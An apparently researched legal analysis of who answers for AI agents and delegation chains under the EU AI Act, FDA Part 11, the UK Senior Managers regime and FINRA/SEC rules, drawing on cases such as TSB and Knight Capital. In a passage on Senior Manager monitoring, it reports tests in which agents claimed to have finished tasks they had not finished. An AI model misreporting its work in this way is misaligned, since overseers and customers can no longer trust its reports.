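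The Act also sets no limit on how many agents one person may oversee. Article 14 requires measures commensurate with the risks, the level of autonomy and the context, so one person could supervise several simple agents. But if twenty recruitment agents each produce thirty rankings an hour, a lone overseer who looks at every ranking has six seconds for each. She probably couldn't interpret them correctly in that time. Other software could choose which rankings to show her, but it couldn't replace her because the overseer must be a natural person.

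Outside biometric identification, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires the deployer to publish the overseer's name or attach it to individual decisions. The supermarket could assign the work to a rotating team. A regulator could probably work out from staff records who was on duty, but an applicant could not.

### When connecting an agent turns a firm into a provider

A deployer can acquire the provider's much heavier duties without intending to. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens to a deployer, or to any other third party, that does one of the following:

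- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards;
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The change of purpose is the easiest to make by accident. The supermarket might tell a general office agent to rank job applicants, even though the agent's seller has clearly and consistently excluded recruitment. The supermarket would then become the provider of a high-risk system and have to assess whether it conforms to the Act. Article 25(2), as amended by the Omnibus, normally requires the original provider to give the new one sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system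 into a high-risk one. In that case, the supermarket would owe all of a provider's duties while lacking much of the information it needs to perform them.

The roles would be reversed if the seller had marketed its agent as good for every task. The European Commission's draft guidelines would then treat the agent as high-risk from the beginning, so the seller would be the provider and the supermarket only a deployer. Who is accountable for the system can therefore depend on marketing material that the rejected applicant has never seen.

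Connecting an outside agent to a recruitment agent that is already high-risk can turn the supermarket from a deployer into a provider, if the connection is a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's purpose. If the provider planned for an employment-checking agent and tested the combination, the supermarket stays a deployer when it connects one. If the provider didn't, and the overseer can no longer see why applicants are losing points, the supermarket has probably made a substantial modification and become the provider.

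It is less clear what happens when no employee chooses the connection, as when an orchestrator might find the employment-checking agent by itself halfway through a task. One could argue that the supermarket modified the system by allowing such searches, or that the original provider should have foreseen them, particularly because the Act's definition of foreseeable misuse includes interaction with other AI systems. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, according to a footnote in its draft on high-risk systems, and this example would be useful to include.

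Supplying a part does not by itself make the outside company the provider of the recruitment system, but Article 25(4) requires the supplier and the provider to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. When agents meet during a task, the requirement has the same weakness as the GDPR's rules on sub-processors.

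Gardhouse and colleagues point to a wider gap. Many of the tools that agents depend on come from companies that provide neither an AI system nor an AI model, so the Act governs these companies mainly through their contracts with other firms. The AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that these will be enough to secure the necessary information and technical cooperation. In practice, an outsider will usually be able to identify a responsible firm under Article 25, but that firm may be the one that least understands the component that caused the problem.

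### Logs and the right to an explanation

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system operates. Under Article 26(6), deployers must keep these logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control".

That limit matters when one agent consults another. The supermarket's logs may show that its agent asked the outside agent about an applicant and received the answer "unreliable", but the reasons are on the outside company's servers. Unless that company's agent is itself high-risk, the Act imposes no direct duty on the company to keep them, so whether it does depends on the written agreement. An investigator could establish that the applicant lost an interview because of the outside agent's answer, but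 never learn the reasons for that answer.

Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation from a deployer that has made a decision about her based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the systems in Annex III except those for critical infrastructure. The deployer must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

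Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that are not solely automated. If the HR officer seriously considers an application and then rejects it partly because of the agent's ranking, the applicant may have no case under Article 22 but can still ask for an explanation under Article 86. Article 86 does not apply where EU law already gives her an equivalent right. It will therefore matter most for decisions in which a human took a real part, but it does not entitle her to know who that human was.

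*Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the date the right starts to apply. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that decide this for Annex III systems do not apply until December 2027. An applicant who relied on Article 86 before then would face the objection that the system did not yet legally count as high-risk.

If the supermarket refuses to explain, she can complain to the national market surveillance authority, the body that enforces product rules. The Act itself does not let her sue, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, so she would need to base a lawsuit on another law.

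### Can an agent that drifts comply at all?

An agent may behave differently after a year in use, even if nobody deliberately changes it. The supermarket's agent might remember which applicants the managers liked and gradually come to favour people who live close to a shop. Nannini and colleagues argue that high-risk agents cannot lawfully enter the EU market if their providers cannot trace such drift.

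Their argument starts from the assessment a provider carries out before selling a system, which covers the behaviour the provider foresaw and tested. An agent that picks tools from a documented list, or looks up documents during a task, can stay within that assessment. An agent that keeps updating its underlying model from new data may undergo a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for this. The hardest case is drift that emerges as an agent builds up memory across sessions or combines its tools to do things nobody documented. A provider that can't detect such a change can't know whether the agent is still the system it assessed, and so can't show that it meets the requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness and logging.

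The Act's text supports this argument. Article 12 requires logs that help to identify a substantial modification, and logs that cannot reveal drift arguably don't meet that requirement. Product law also doesn't usually excuse a manufacturer just because nobody knows how to make its product safe.

Nannini and colleagues overstate the timing, however. In April 2026 they called the requirements "already binding" and the ban on such agents "the current legal position", but the high-risk duties would not yet have applied even under the original timetable. The requirements are also matters of degree. Article 14 refers to what is appropriate and proportionate, and Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and systems that are "as resilient as possible". An authority could accept a provider that detects most drift and reacts quickly, so the argument is strongest against a provider that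 doesn't look for drift at all.

Nannini and colleagues' conclusion also depends heavily on the word "untraceable". They suggest that providers save regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and policies, compare its behaviour with the assessed baseline, and reassess it when the difference passes a set threshold. Their conclusion would not apply to an agent monitored this way. They are more pessimistic about delegation chains, for which they say nobody has yet published the evaluation methods a provider would need to demonstrate compliance. If they are right, compliance is harder for high-risk chains than for single agents, and better records alone won't solve the problem.

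Gardhouse and colleagues start from a similar difficulty but reach a different conclusion. They describe a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The first attempt lost money. With improved models and a second agent acting as "CEO", the business did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The models are now old and the stakes were small, but the episode shows that a test in one workplace may reveal little about another. Gardhouse and colleagues infer that the Act suits systems with stable risks and that policymakers need to change course. Nannini and colleagues instead consider the law usable as it stands and think providers must change.

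The Act's wording better supports Nannini and colleagues, because its requirements contain no exemption for agents that are hard to understand. But Gardhouse and colleagues' account of enforcement suggests that the ban may have little effect in practice. Most providers assess their own systems, and the technical standards are likely to describe how to measure accuracy without setting a required level. The AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025. National authorities, which will do most of the enforcement on high-risk systems, were still deciding on their structure and staffing in mid-2026. A provider that believes its agent has stayed within bounds can therefore declare that it complies, and an authority may not examine that claim until after the agent has harmed someone.

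## FDA electronic records rules: the individual who signs

Many records in US drug manufacturing are incomplete until a particular person signs them, whereas an overseer under the AI Act can do her job without her name appearing on any decision. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations in 1997 so that companies could keep and sign such records on computers. It applies to most products FDA regulates, including medical devices, whose manufacturers have their own quality rules. Drug manufacturing shows most clearly how Part 11 works.

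### What Part 11 adds to other rules

Drug companies met with FDA in 1991 to ask how they could go paperless. eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), the current text of Part 11, sets the conditions under which FDA accepts electronic records and signatures as equivalent to paper ones. Companies may still use paper and ink.

Other regulations, which FDA calls predicate rules, determine which records a company must keep and who must approve or sign them. Under one of these, eCFR's *Production record review*, a drug manufacturer's quality control unit must review and approve all production records before the company releases a batch. The unit must also approve or reject procedures, other records and products. Another rule, section 211.186, covers the master production record, the standard recipe for every batch. One person must prepare this record and a second must independently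 check it, and both must date and sign it.

FDA narrowed the scope of Part 11 after companies complained about its cost. FDA's non-binding guidance *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003) applies Part 11 to an electronic record that stays within the company only if a predicate rule requires the record and the company relies on the electronic version. FDA also said it would not enforce several provisions, including the one on audit trails, while it reconsidered them. It continued to enforce the provisions on signatures and individual accountability. FDA expected to revise the rule, but the audit trail provision still had its 1997 wording in August 2026.

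### The link between an act and a person

Section 11.3 defines an electronic signature as computer data "executed, adopted, or authorized by an individual" to be the binding equivalent of that individual's handwritten signature. The draft used "person" instead of "individual", and in US food and drug law "person" includes companies. In the preamble to the rule, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), FDA explains that it changed the word to make clear that signatures belong to human beings. It rejected a request to let organisations have their own signatures, and told another commenter that "persons" excludes devices.

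Under sections 11.100 and 11.200, an electronic signature must be unique to one individual, whose identity the company must verify first, and only that person may use it. Unless the signature is biometric, it needs at least two components, such as a user code and a password. The company must run the system so that anyone else could use the signature only if two or more people colluded. Under section 11.50, the signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship.

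For the many acts that leave no signature, section 11.10(e) requires a secure, computer-generated and time-stamped audit trail of "operator entries and actions" that create, modify or delete records. Section 11.10(j) requires written policies that hold individuals accountable for "actions initiated under their electronic signatures". Some companies wanted an exception for employees whose signatures had been compromised. FDA refused, but accepted that there should be reasonable limits on disciplining an employee who was not at fault.

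These provisions usually let an FDA inspector trace a signed record to a named human. Article 22 of the GDPR does not guarantee this, and the AI Act guarantees it only for biometric identification. Patients can't trace the record themselves, because Part 11 opens the records to FDA but not to the public. Part 11 also does much less to establish whether the signer could have affected the result. FDA explained that section 11.50 is meant to document who signed, and does not protect against inaccurate entries.

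### An agent drafts and a human signs

Suppose a tablet manufacturer has an agent draft a new master production record. A production chemist reads the draft, corrects a mixing time and signs it. A colleague in the quality unit checks it and signs too. Each uses their own password, and the record shows both names and what each signature means. These signatures satisfy sections 11.3, 11.50, 11.100 and 11.200.

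The predicate rule requires a person to prepare the record, which is hard to apply when an agent writes the draft. A chemist who has checked every line against the development data can reasonably claim to have prepared it, even if she typed very little. If she only skimmed it, she can't, and the word "authorship" beside her name would be misleading. Part 11 does little to slow her down. In one continuous session, she must enter both components for the first signature, but only one, such as her password, for each signature after that. If an agent produced forty drafts overnight, she could validly sign them all by mid-morning.

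The drafts may fall outside Part 11, depending on what the company relies on, according to BioPharm International's *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (2026). If the official record is the final document in a document-management system, the company can concentrate on that system. If the company would also need the source material, review history or approvals in its AI workspace to defend the record, Part 11 may also cover the workspace.

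### An agent works under a human's login

If a laboratory analyst lets an agent enter test results with her user code and password, the audit trail will show her name beside entries she didn't make. *How GMPs & Data Integrity Align for Safer Products & Swifter Approvals*, from the pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE, states that anyone who enters data must be identifiable through their login, and accepts shared accounts only for viewing. Sharing her login also defeats the checks required by section 11.10(g), which are meant to ensure that only authorised individuals can use the system or alter a record, because the system can't distinguish the agent from the analyst.

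If the agent also signs the results, it breaks section 11.200 because the signature's genuine owner has not used it, even if she consented. Commenters asked FDA to guard only against "unauthorized use" of a signature, but FDA refused because the phrase could imply that using someone else's signature is acceptable with permission. A human delegate must sign his own name and note that he is acting for somebody else. An agent can't do this because it is not an individual and so has no signature of its own.

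A company might reply that section 11.3 covers signatures "authorized by an individual" as well as those an individual executes. On this view, the head of quality could give an agent standing permission to sign every test certificate whose results fall within set limits. She would exercise her judgement once, when setting those limits. For routine results, this might be safer than having her click through hundreds of certificates.

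The text does not support this argument well. Under section 11.3, the individual authorises a set of symbols to count as her signature. Section 11.200 separately governs who may use that signature afterwards. FDA objected to people lending out their signature stamps unless the record made clear that the owner had not signed. For repeated signatures in one session, it expected controls such as keeping the signer close to the workstation and logging her out after a short period of inactivity. An agent that signs certificates overnight while she is away would hardly fit those controls.

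The rules still allow some automation. If the head of quality opens a list of certificates, reviews them and presses a button that signs them all, she has used her own signature. She could also approve a procedure that lets an agent carry out unsigned steps through its own account, provided no predicate rule requires a person to sign for each step. Allowing this requires a generous reading of section 11.10(g), which refers to authorised individuals, but laboratory instruments have long written data to records without being identified as staff.

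### One agent has another change a record

Suppose a planning manager tells an agent to tidy up the warehouse's stock records, and nobody borrows a login or signs anything. The agent delegates the job of reconciling expiry dates to a second agent, which changes the date on a batch of tablets.

Whether section 11.10(e) requires an audit trail of that change depends on who the "operator" is. The draft rule would have applied every time software wrote to a file. Companies objected that this would include temporary files and other background activity, so FDA limited the provision to operators. It wrote that its main concern "at this time" was the integrity of human actions, and that it would propose changes if experience showed a need to track devices. This suggests the second agent's change falls outside the requirement. But elsewhere in the preamble, FDA wrote that all changes to existing records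 need to be documented, partly to establish individual responsibility.

One could reconcile the two passages by treating the manager as the operator and the new date as a result of her action. But an audit trail that recorded only her instruction would not show how the date came to change.

Section 11.10(j) might apply, since an action "initiated" under a signature could include one taken two agents later. If the manager signed her instruction, she may be accountable for the new date, but if she only typed it into a chat window, there is no signature and the provision doesn't apply. Section 11.10(g) is clearer, because it lets only authorised individuals alter a record, and the second agent is not an individual. A system that lets the agent write to the stock records without checking whether an authorised person is behind the request breaks this requirement on its ordinary wording.

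If another company controls access to the records, section 11.30 requires extra safeguards, such as encryption, where necessary. These safeguards protect the data from tampering but do not identify who ordered a change.

The audit trail provision would matter most in this case, but FDA chose in 2003 not to enforce it. Predicate rules may still require the company to record dates or preserve earlier entries. Beyond that, whether an inspector can trace the new expiry date to the manager depends largely on what the company chose to log.

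### The Purolea warning letter

In April 2026, FDA sent a warning letter to the owner of Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan, over the drug company's use of AI agents, although for a simpler failure. ECA's *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter* describes the letter as FDA's first relating to AI. The company made homeopathic products, including treatments for shingles and genital herpes.

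According to FDA's letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the owner told investigators she had used AI agents to help the firm comply with FDA regulations. The agents had created drug product specifications, procedures, and master production or control records. Investigators also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, which means gathering evidence that a manufacturing process consistently yields a product that meets its specifications. The owner replied that she did not know this was legally required because the AI agent she used had never told her.

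FDA treated the failure to review the agents' documents as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality and purity. It cited section 211.100 for the missing validation. If Purolea resumes production and uses AI to help with these activities, an "authorized human representative" of its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an agent.

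The letter enforces manufacturing rules and does not cite Part 11. FDA's complaint was that the firm had not reviewed the documents, so it did not matter whose electronic signature was on them. Section 211.22 of the manufacturing rules assigns approval to a unit. FDA's demand for a human representative makes that rule more specific, because it means the unit cannot leave approval to software.

Kalie Richardson, a lawyer quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), does not think FDA objects to AI drafting. She thinks the problem was that nobody at Purolea knew enough about manufacturing rules to notice when the AI was wrong. If she is right, human clearance alone would not have solved the problem. A reviewer could have checked every document the agents wrote and still missed the lack of process validation, because no document covered it.

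Purolea is an easy case, so it is weak evidence of how FDA would treat a competent manufacturer. Investigators also found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. Purolea had already stopped making drugs, so it may never have to carry out FDA's demand. The findings in a warning letter are also the regulator's own, and no court has tested them.

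FDA's demand to clear "any output" presumably covers only the output on which the company acts, since clearing every message would be unworkable in a chain where sub-agents exchange hundreds of them. FDA also reminded the owner that it regards contractors as extensions of the manufacturer, and that she is responsible for her drugs' quality regardless of her agreements with a contract facility. FDA was writing about businesses such as testing laboratories and packagers, but a manufacturer would struggle to explain why the same principle should not apply when its agent delegates to a vendor's agent.

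### The executive who signed nothing

US law can also hold a person liable whose name is on none of the records. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court reinstated the conviction of John Park, president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. FDA inspectors had found rodents in the company's Baltimore warehouse after the agency warned Park about insanitary conditions in Philadelphia. Park argued that he had relied on subordinates to deal with the problem.

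The court held that prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. They did not have to prove that he intended it or took part in it. His fine was $250, but the offence can also carry a prison sentence.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine holds people accountable because of their authority in the company. It applies to crimes under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which treats a drug as adulterated if its manufacturer breaks the manufacturing rules. An executive could therefore be prosecuted if agents' unreviewed work led to such a breach. A gap in the audit trail offers little protection, because the executive's liability rests on authority. In United States v. Park, an executive was convicted even though he had delegated the work to subordinates, and delegating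 it to software probably wouldn't be a defense either.

An executive can argue in her defence that she was powerless to prevent the violation. A long delegation chain gives this defence some support, since she may have had no way to foresee what a vendor's agent would do. Prosecutors could answer that she had the authority to require human approval or to refuse to deploy the agents. That answer is strong, but in hindsight it would work against almost any executive, including one who had taken sensible precautions. Prosecutors use the doctrine sparingly, which reduces the risk of unfairness but weakens the deterrent.

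### Europe's Annexes 11 and 22

Annex 11 of the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP) for drugs covers computerised systems. The version in force dates from 2011. Like Part 11, it requires each electronic signature to be linked to its record and to include the date and time. It is more specific than Part 11 about who approves a finished batch. Only a Qualified Person, an expert whom EU law requires drug manufacturers to have, may certify the batch for release, and the system must record who did so.

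European regulators are revising Annex 11 and preparing a new Annex 22 on AI. They published drafts in July 2025 and took comments until 7 October. The Annex 11 draft would require all users to have personal accounts and would treat shared accounts as a violation of data integrity unless they were read-only, so the analyst who lent her login to an agent would also violate the European rule. In May 2026, slides from Ireland's medicines regulator, HPRA (2026), still listed the revision as a draft whose consultation had closed.

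Annex 22 was also still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to consultant Sachin Bhandari's Pharmaceutical Online column, *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. It had drawn about 1,300 comments, and in February the European Medicines Agency expected a final text by the end of the year.

The draft would keep most current agents out of work that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would allow only models that do not change in use and always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used" there. In less critical work, qualified people would be responsible for checking that generative AI's outputs suit their intended use. FDA's letter to Purolea does not ban generative AI from critical work.

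For the models it permits, draft Annex 22 covers the effectiveness of human review more fully than Part 11 does. A company may test a model less thoroughly if a human operator makes the final decision, but must then document the operator's responsibility and monitor their performance as it would any other manual process. Depending on the risk, someone may have to review every output.

Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool classified manufacturing problems by risk. The quality team checked and approved every classification but still missed errors. When the client compared several months of results, it found that the tool had rated every problem at one packaging site as low or medium, though some should have been rated high. The tool had learned from a sterile manufacturing site, and it gave lower ratings when familiar words such as "sterile" were missing. Each classification had looked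 plausible to the person who approved it.

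## Financial supervision: the senior manager, the supervisor and the algorithm's designer

UK banks must tell their regulators in advance which executive answers for each part of the business, whereas a drug company's records show who approved a document after it was drafted. US securities rules require firms to identify supervisors and the people who design trading algorithms. Banks and brokers have let software act at high speed for decades, so failures much like the ones people now fear from agents have already tested some of these rules.

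### What a UK regulator must prove

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) began with banks in March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. Two regulators enforce it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the safety of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and markets. A Senior Manager is an individual a regulator has approved for a specified function, such as chief executive or head of operations.

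Each Senior Manager has a statement of responsibilities setting out the areas he or she answers for. Banks must keep a map of how these areas fit together, so that no part of the business is left without a Senior Manager. Firms must also allocate certain "prescribed responsibilities", and the Bank of England notes that one of these is compliance with the PRA's rules on outsourcing.

A customer can look up a firm's Senior Managers and their functions on the FCA's public register, but firms send the statements of responsibilities only to the regulators. If an AI agent froze her account, she could find out who her bank's head of operations is, but not whether that person is responsible for the agent.

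Being named does not make a Senior Manager liable for everything that goes wrong. Under the duty of responsibility in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the regulator must prove that:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the person was a Senior Manager at the time;
- he or she was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred;
- he or she did not take the steps that one could reasonably expect of someone in that position to prevent the breach or stop it.

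An earlier version of the law would have made Senior Managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but Parliament dropped that requirement in 2016. A Senior Manager who took reasonable steps has a defence, even if an agent does a great deal of damage.

The regulators can also act against a Senior Manager who breaks their conduct rules. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, these require her to take reasonable steps to ensure that the business is under effective control and complies with regulation. She must also take reasonable steps to ensure that she delegates only to an "appropriate person" and oversees that person effectively. An agent isn't a person, so one could argue that a Senior Manager may not delegate to it at all. A regulator seems more likely to treat the agent as part of the business that she has to control. On either reading, she can't blame the agent as she might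 blame a person she had delegated to.

### Carlos Abarca and TSB's 85 subcontractors

The PRA's case against Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of TSB Bank, was the first UK enforcement action for breach of the Senior Manager conduct rules, according to the law firm Linklaters. The case concerned a long chain of suppliers and did not involve AI.

TSB was moving from the IT platform of its former owner, Lloyds, to a new one. It hired SABIS, the IT subsidiaries of its Spanish parent company, to build, test and run the new platform. SABIS relied on other companies in turn. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) counts 85 of them, 11 of which supplied critical or important services. SABIS was contractually responsible to TSB for their work, but TSB had no direct contracts with them.

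TSB moved to its new platform over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data transferred successfully, but online, telephone and mobile banking failed, and the problems affected all 550 branches. By then it was practically impossible to return to the old platform. TSB had 5.2 million customers, and some of them waited more than six months for normal service, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*. The bank paid £32.7 million in redress, and the two regulators fined it £48.65 million.

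About two weeks before the move, SABIS had sent Abarca a letter expressing confidence that the platform was ready. It cited confirmations that SABIS had received, or expected to receive, from four critical suppliers. Some tests were unfinished, and the suppliers had attached caveats. The PRA found that the assurances were partly statements of good intention or expectation. Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' confirmations critically. He told the board in one paragraph that he was satisfied with the letter. The board's papers included a 972-page memo on whether to go ahead, but not the letter. He had also failed to ensure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after problems with services that had already gone live.

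The PRA set his fine at £116,600 and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled. It found that his conduct fell "outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his job. Taylor Wessing (2023), another law firm, treats this phrase as the PRA's test for reasonable steps. Under such a test, two competent managers could respond differently to the same risk and both be within the range.

Abarca was easy to identify. His statement of responsibilities covered the migration, the bank's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt services, and records showed how he and another Senior Manager had divided responsibility for outsourcing. He could also affect the outcome, as he had in September 2017, when he was instrumental in postponing the migration.

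The PRA also decided that it was not enough for the 85 suppliers to work under contracts that met its outsourcing rules. Firms using agents might want to rely on such contracts as a defence. If each company in a delegation chain held the next one liable, as Tomašev and colleagues propose, those agreements could settle who pays, but a Senior Manager would still have to find out whether the chain worked.

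Because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning. TSB also had years to learn who its suppliers were, unlike a firm whose agent delegates through a chain of other agents. A savings bank, for example, might use an agent to move customers' money to accounts with better rates. The agent asks a comparison company's agent for offers, and that agent consults others that the bank has never heard of. The bank's head of operations can't check each answer before the money moves, but she can decide which outside agents the bank's own agent may consult, cap the amounts, test what happens when an answer is false, and review the arrangement after the first mistake. A regulator following the PRA's reasoning would probably judge her on those earlier choices.

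How she monitored the results would also matter. In the tests by Shapira and colleagues, agents reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. If the head of operations accepted such reports for months without comparing them with customers' balances, she would be in much the same position as Abarca was with his letter.

### What regulators have told Senior Managers about autonomous systems

The FCA has ruled out new regulations for AI and relies on existing ones such as the SM&CR and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that the FCA would apply both to agents and hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing. The SM&CR has no separate Senior Manager function for AI. At the savings bank, the head of operations might answer for the agent's software,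 the head of savings for the product and the chief risk officer for the limits on it. Unless the bank recorded this split as carefully as TSB did, their overlapping statements of responsibilities could lead each of them to believe that someone else had tested the agent.

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee published a report on AI in financial services. *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026), by Aveni, a company that sells AI to financial firms, highlights a remark in the report by the FCA's David Geale that individuals are "on the hook" for harm to consumers through AI. The committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how much assurance it expects Senior Managers to have.

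According to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), some in the industry object to making Senior Managers accountable for AI systems they do not fully understand, while the FCA considers it reasonable to expect them to understand the systems. The objection is weak if it means that executives should be accountable only when they can explain every output, since executives have always answered for specialists whose work they couldn't do themselves. It is stronger if the vendor can't explain the system either, because then the executive has nobody to ask.

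The FCA's board also commissioned a review of AI in retail finance from Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. The Mills Review appeared on 6 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026). The legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that the review found the regulatory framework sound but under strain, and that the difficulty lies in applying it as the human role changes. Aveni adds that the Senior Managers regime works while people operate a system, collaborate with it or advise it, but comes under pressure when they only approve what it does or observe it, because meaningful human control then becomes hard to demonstrate.

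According to Aveni, no firm asked for a different accountability model. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a summary of responses to a 2022 discussion paper, similarly reports that respondents considered the existing regime sufficient for the risks of AI. Firms have an interest in avoiding new rules, so their satisfaction with the current ones is not strong evidence that those rules work. But their executives would bear the personal risk if "reasonable steps" turned out to mean more than they had assumed.

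One of the review's seven recommendations, as listed by the FCA, is to monitor the transition to autonomous models and adapt regulatory frameworks. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expects the Senior Managers regime to stay as it is, with clarification of how it applies to autonomous AI. CMS's *The Mills Review* calls the application of the "reasonable steps" obligation an open question. The law firm HSF Kramer recommends that firms monitor outcomes continuously, track drift and keep evidence of how Senior Managers meet the obligation.

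The FCA published its guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October 2026 and updated it on 1 December. It collects examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervision of firms and its testing programmes. A summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), lists three areas of focus: governance and accountability, operational resilience, and the treatment of customers. The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026). The PRA had criticised Abarca for relying too heavily on SABIS.

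The guidance is less clearly helpful to a Senior Manager deciding how much checking is enough. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks it does little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). On 24 November the FCA added a page on agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The page repeats that regulatory obligations remain with the business and its Senior Managers, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) puts it.

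Enforcement may supply the missing detail. Law360 UK's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect the FCA to act on failings in the use of AI that it has detected at more than 200 companies. For now, a Senior Manager knows she is accountable for the savings bank's agent, but she has no decided case about an agent to compare her precautions with.

### Supervisors, designers and chief executives in the United States

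US brokers answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and to FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires every broker to have a supervisory system. The broker must designate a registered principal (someone qualified as a supervisor) for each type of business and assign every registered employee to a supervisor.

The rule assumes that people do the work being supervised. An agent is not an employee, so the broker does not have to assign it its own supervisor, but the principal in charge of the business line remains responsible for supervising what happens there. FINRA warned in its 2026 oversight report that agents may act without human approval and that their multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace. The responsible principal could therefore be easy to identify but unable to reconstruct what the agent did.

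FINRA also requires some designers of trading software to register. Since January 2017, anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy for shares has had to pass an examination and register as a securities trader. The same applies to anyone who supervises or directs that work day to day. FINRA wanted each firm to have at least one person who understood both the trading strategy and its technical implementation well enough to judge whether the product would comply with the rules. A junior programmer who codes to someone else's specification does not have to register. If a firm buys a ready-made algorithm and doesn't significantly modify it, the person who monitors its performance must register instead.

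This definition identifies a human at the stage when she can most easily change what the software will do, but agents make it harder to apply. A trader might ask a coding agent for a strategy, and that agent might delegate parts of the job to sub-agents. The trader is probably still the person primarily responsible for the design, because she set the aim and accepted the result. But if she couldn't follow the code, the firm's registered designer lacks the knowledge FINRA wanted her to have. If the strategy later rewrites itself overnight, no person has made the modification, and the firm would have to name whoever directs the development work instead.

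Outsiders can check on FINRA's public BrokerCheck website whether someone is registered, but not which algorithms that person designed.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires a broker with access to an exchange to have controls that block orders exceeding preset credit or capital limits, and orders that appear to be mistakes. Each year the broker's chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule, but does not have to know about any particular order. This suits a delegation chain rather well, because the limits apply just before an order reaches the market, however many agents have handled it.

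### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, a technician had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran Knight's order router but missed the eighth, and Knight did not have a second technician review the work. The eighth server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003.

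The router split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to the market. Knight had moved the code that signalled to Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and had not retested it. When the new code's instructions accidentally activated Power Peg, the eighth server kept sending orders. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares.

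Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to any automatic control on its overall exposure.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the market access rule. The SEC also found the chief executive's 2012 certification defective because it did not state that the firm's controls complied with the rule, but it charged no individual. The chief executive was named and could have insisted on better controls, but the duty to certify had not led him to do so.

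FINRA's registration requirement for designers came later and probably wouldn't have prevented the loss. Somebody at Knight may have understood both the router's strategy and its code well, but the mistake occurred when Knight installed the software, after the design work was over.

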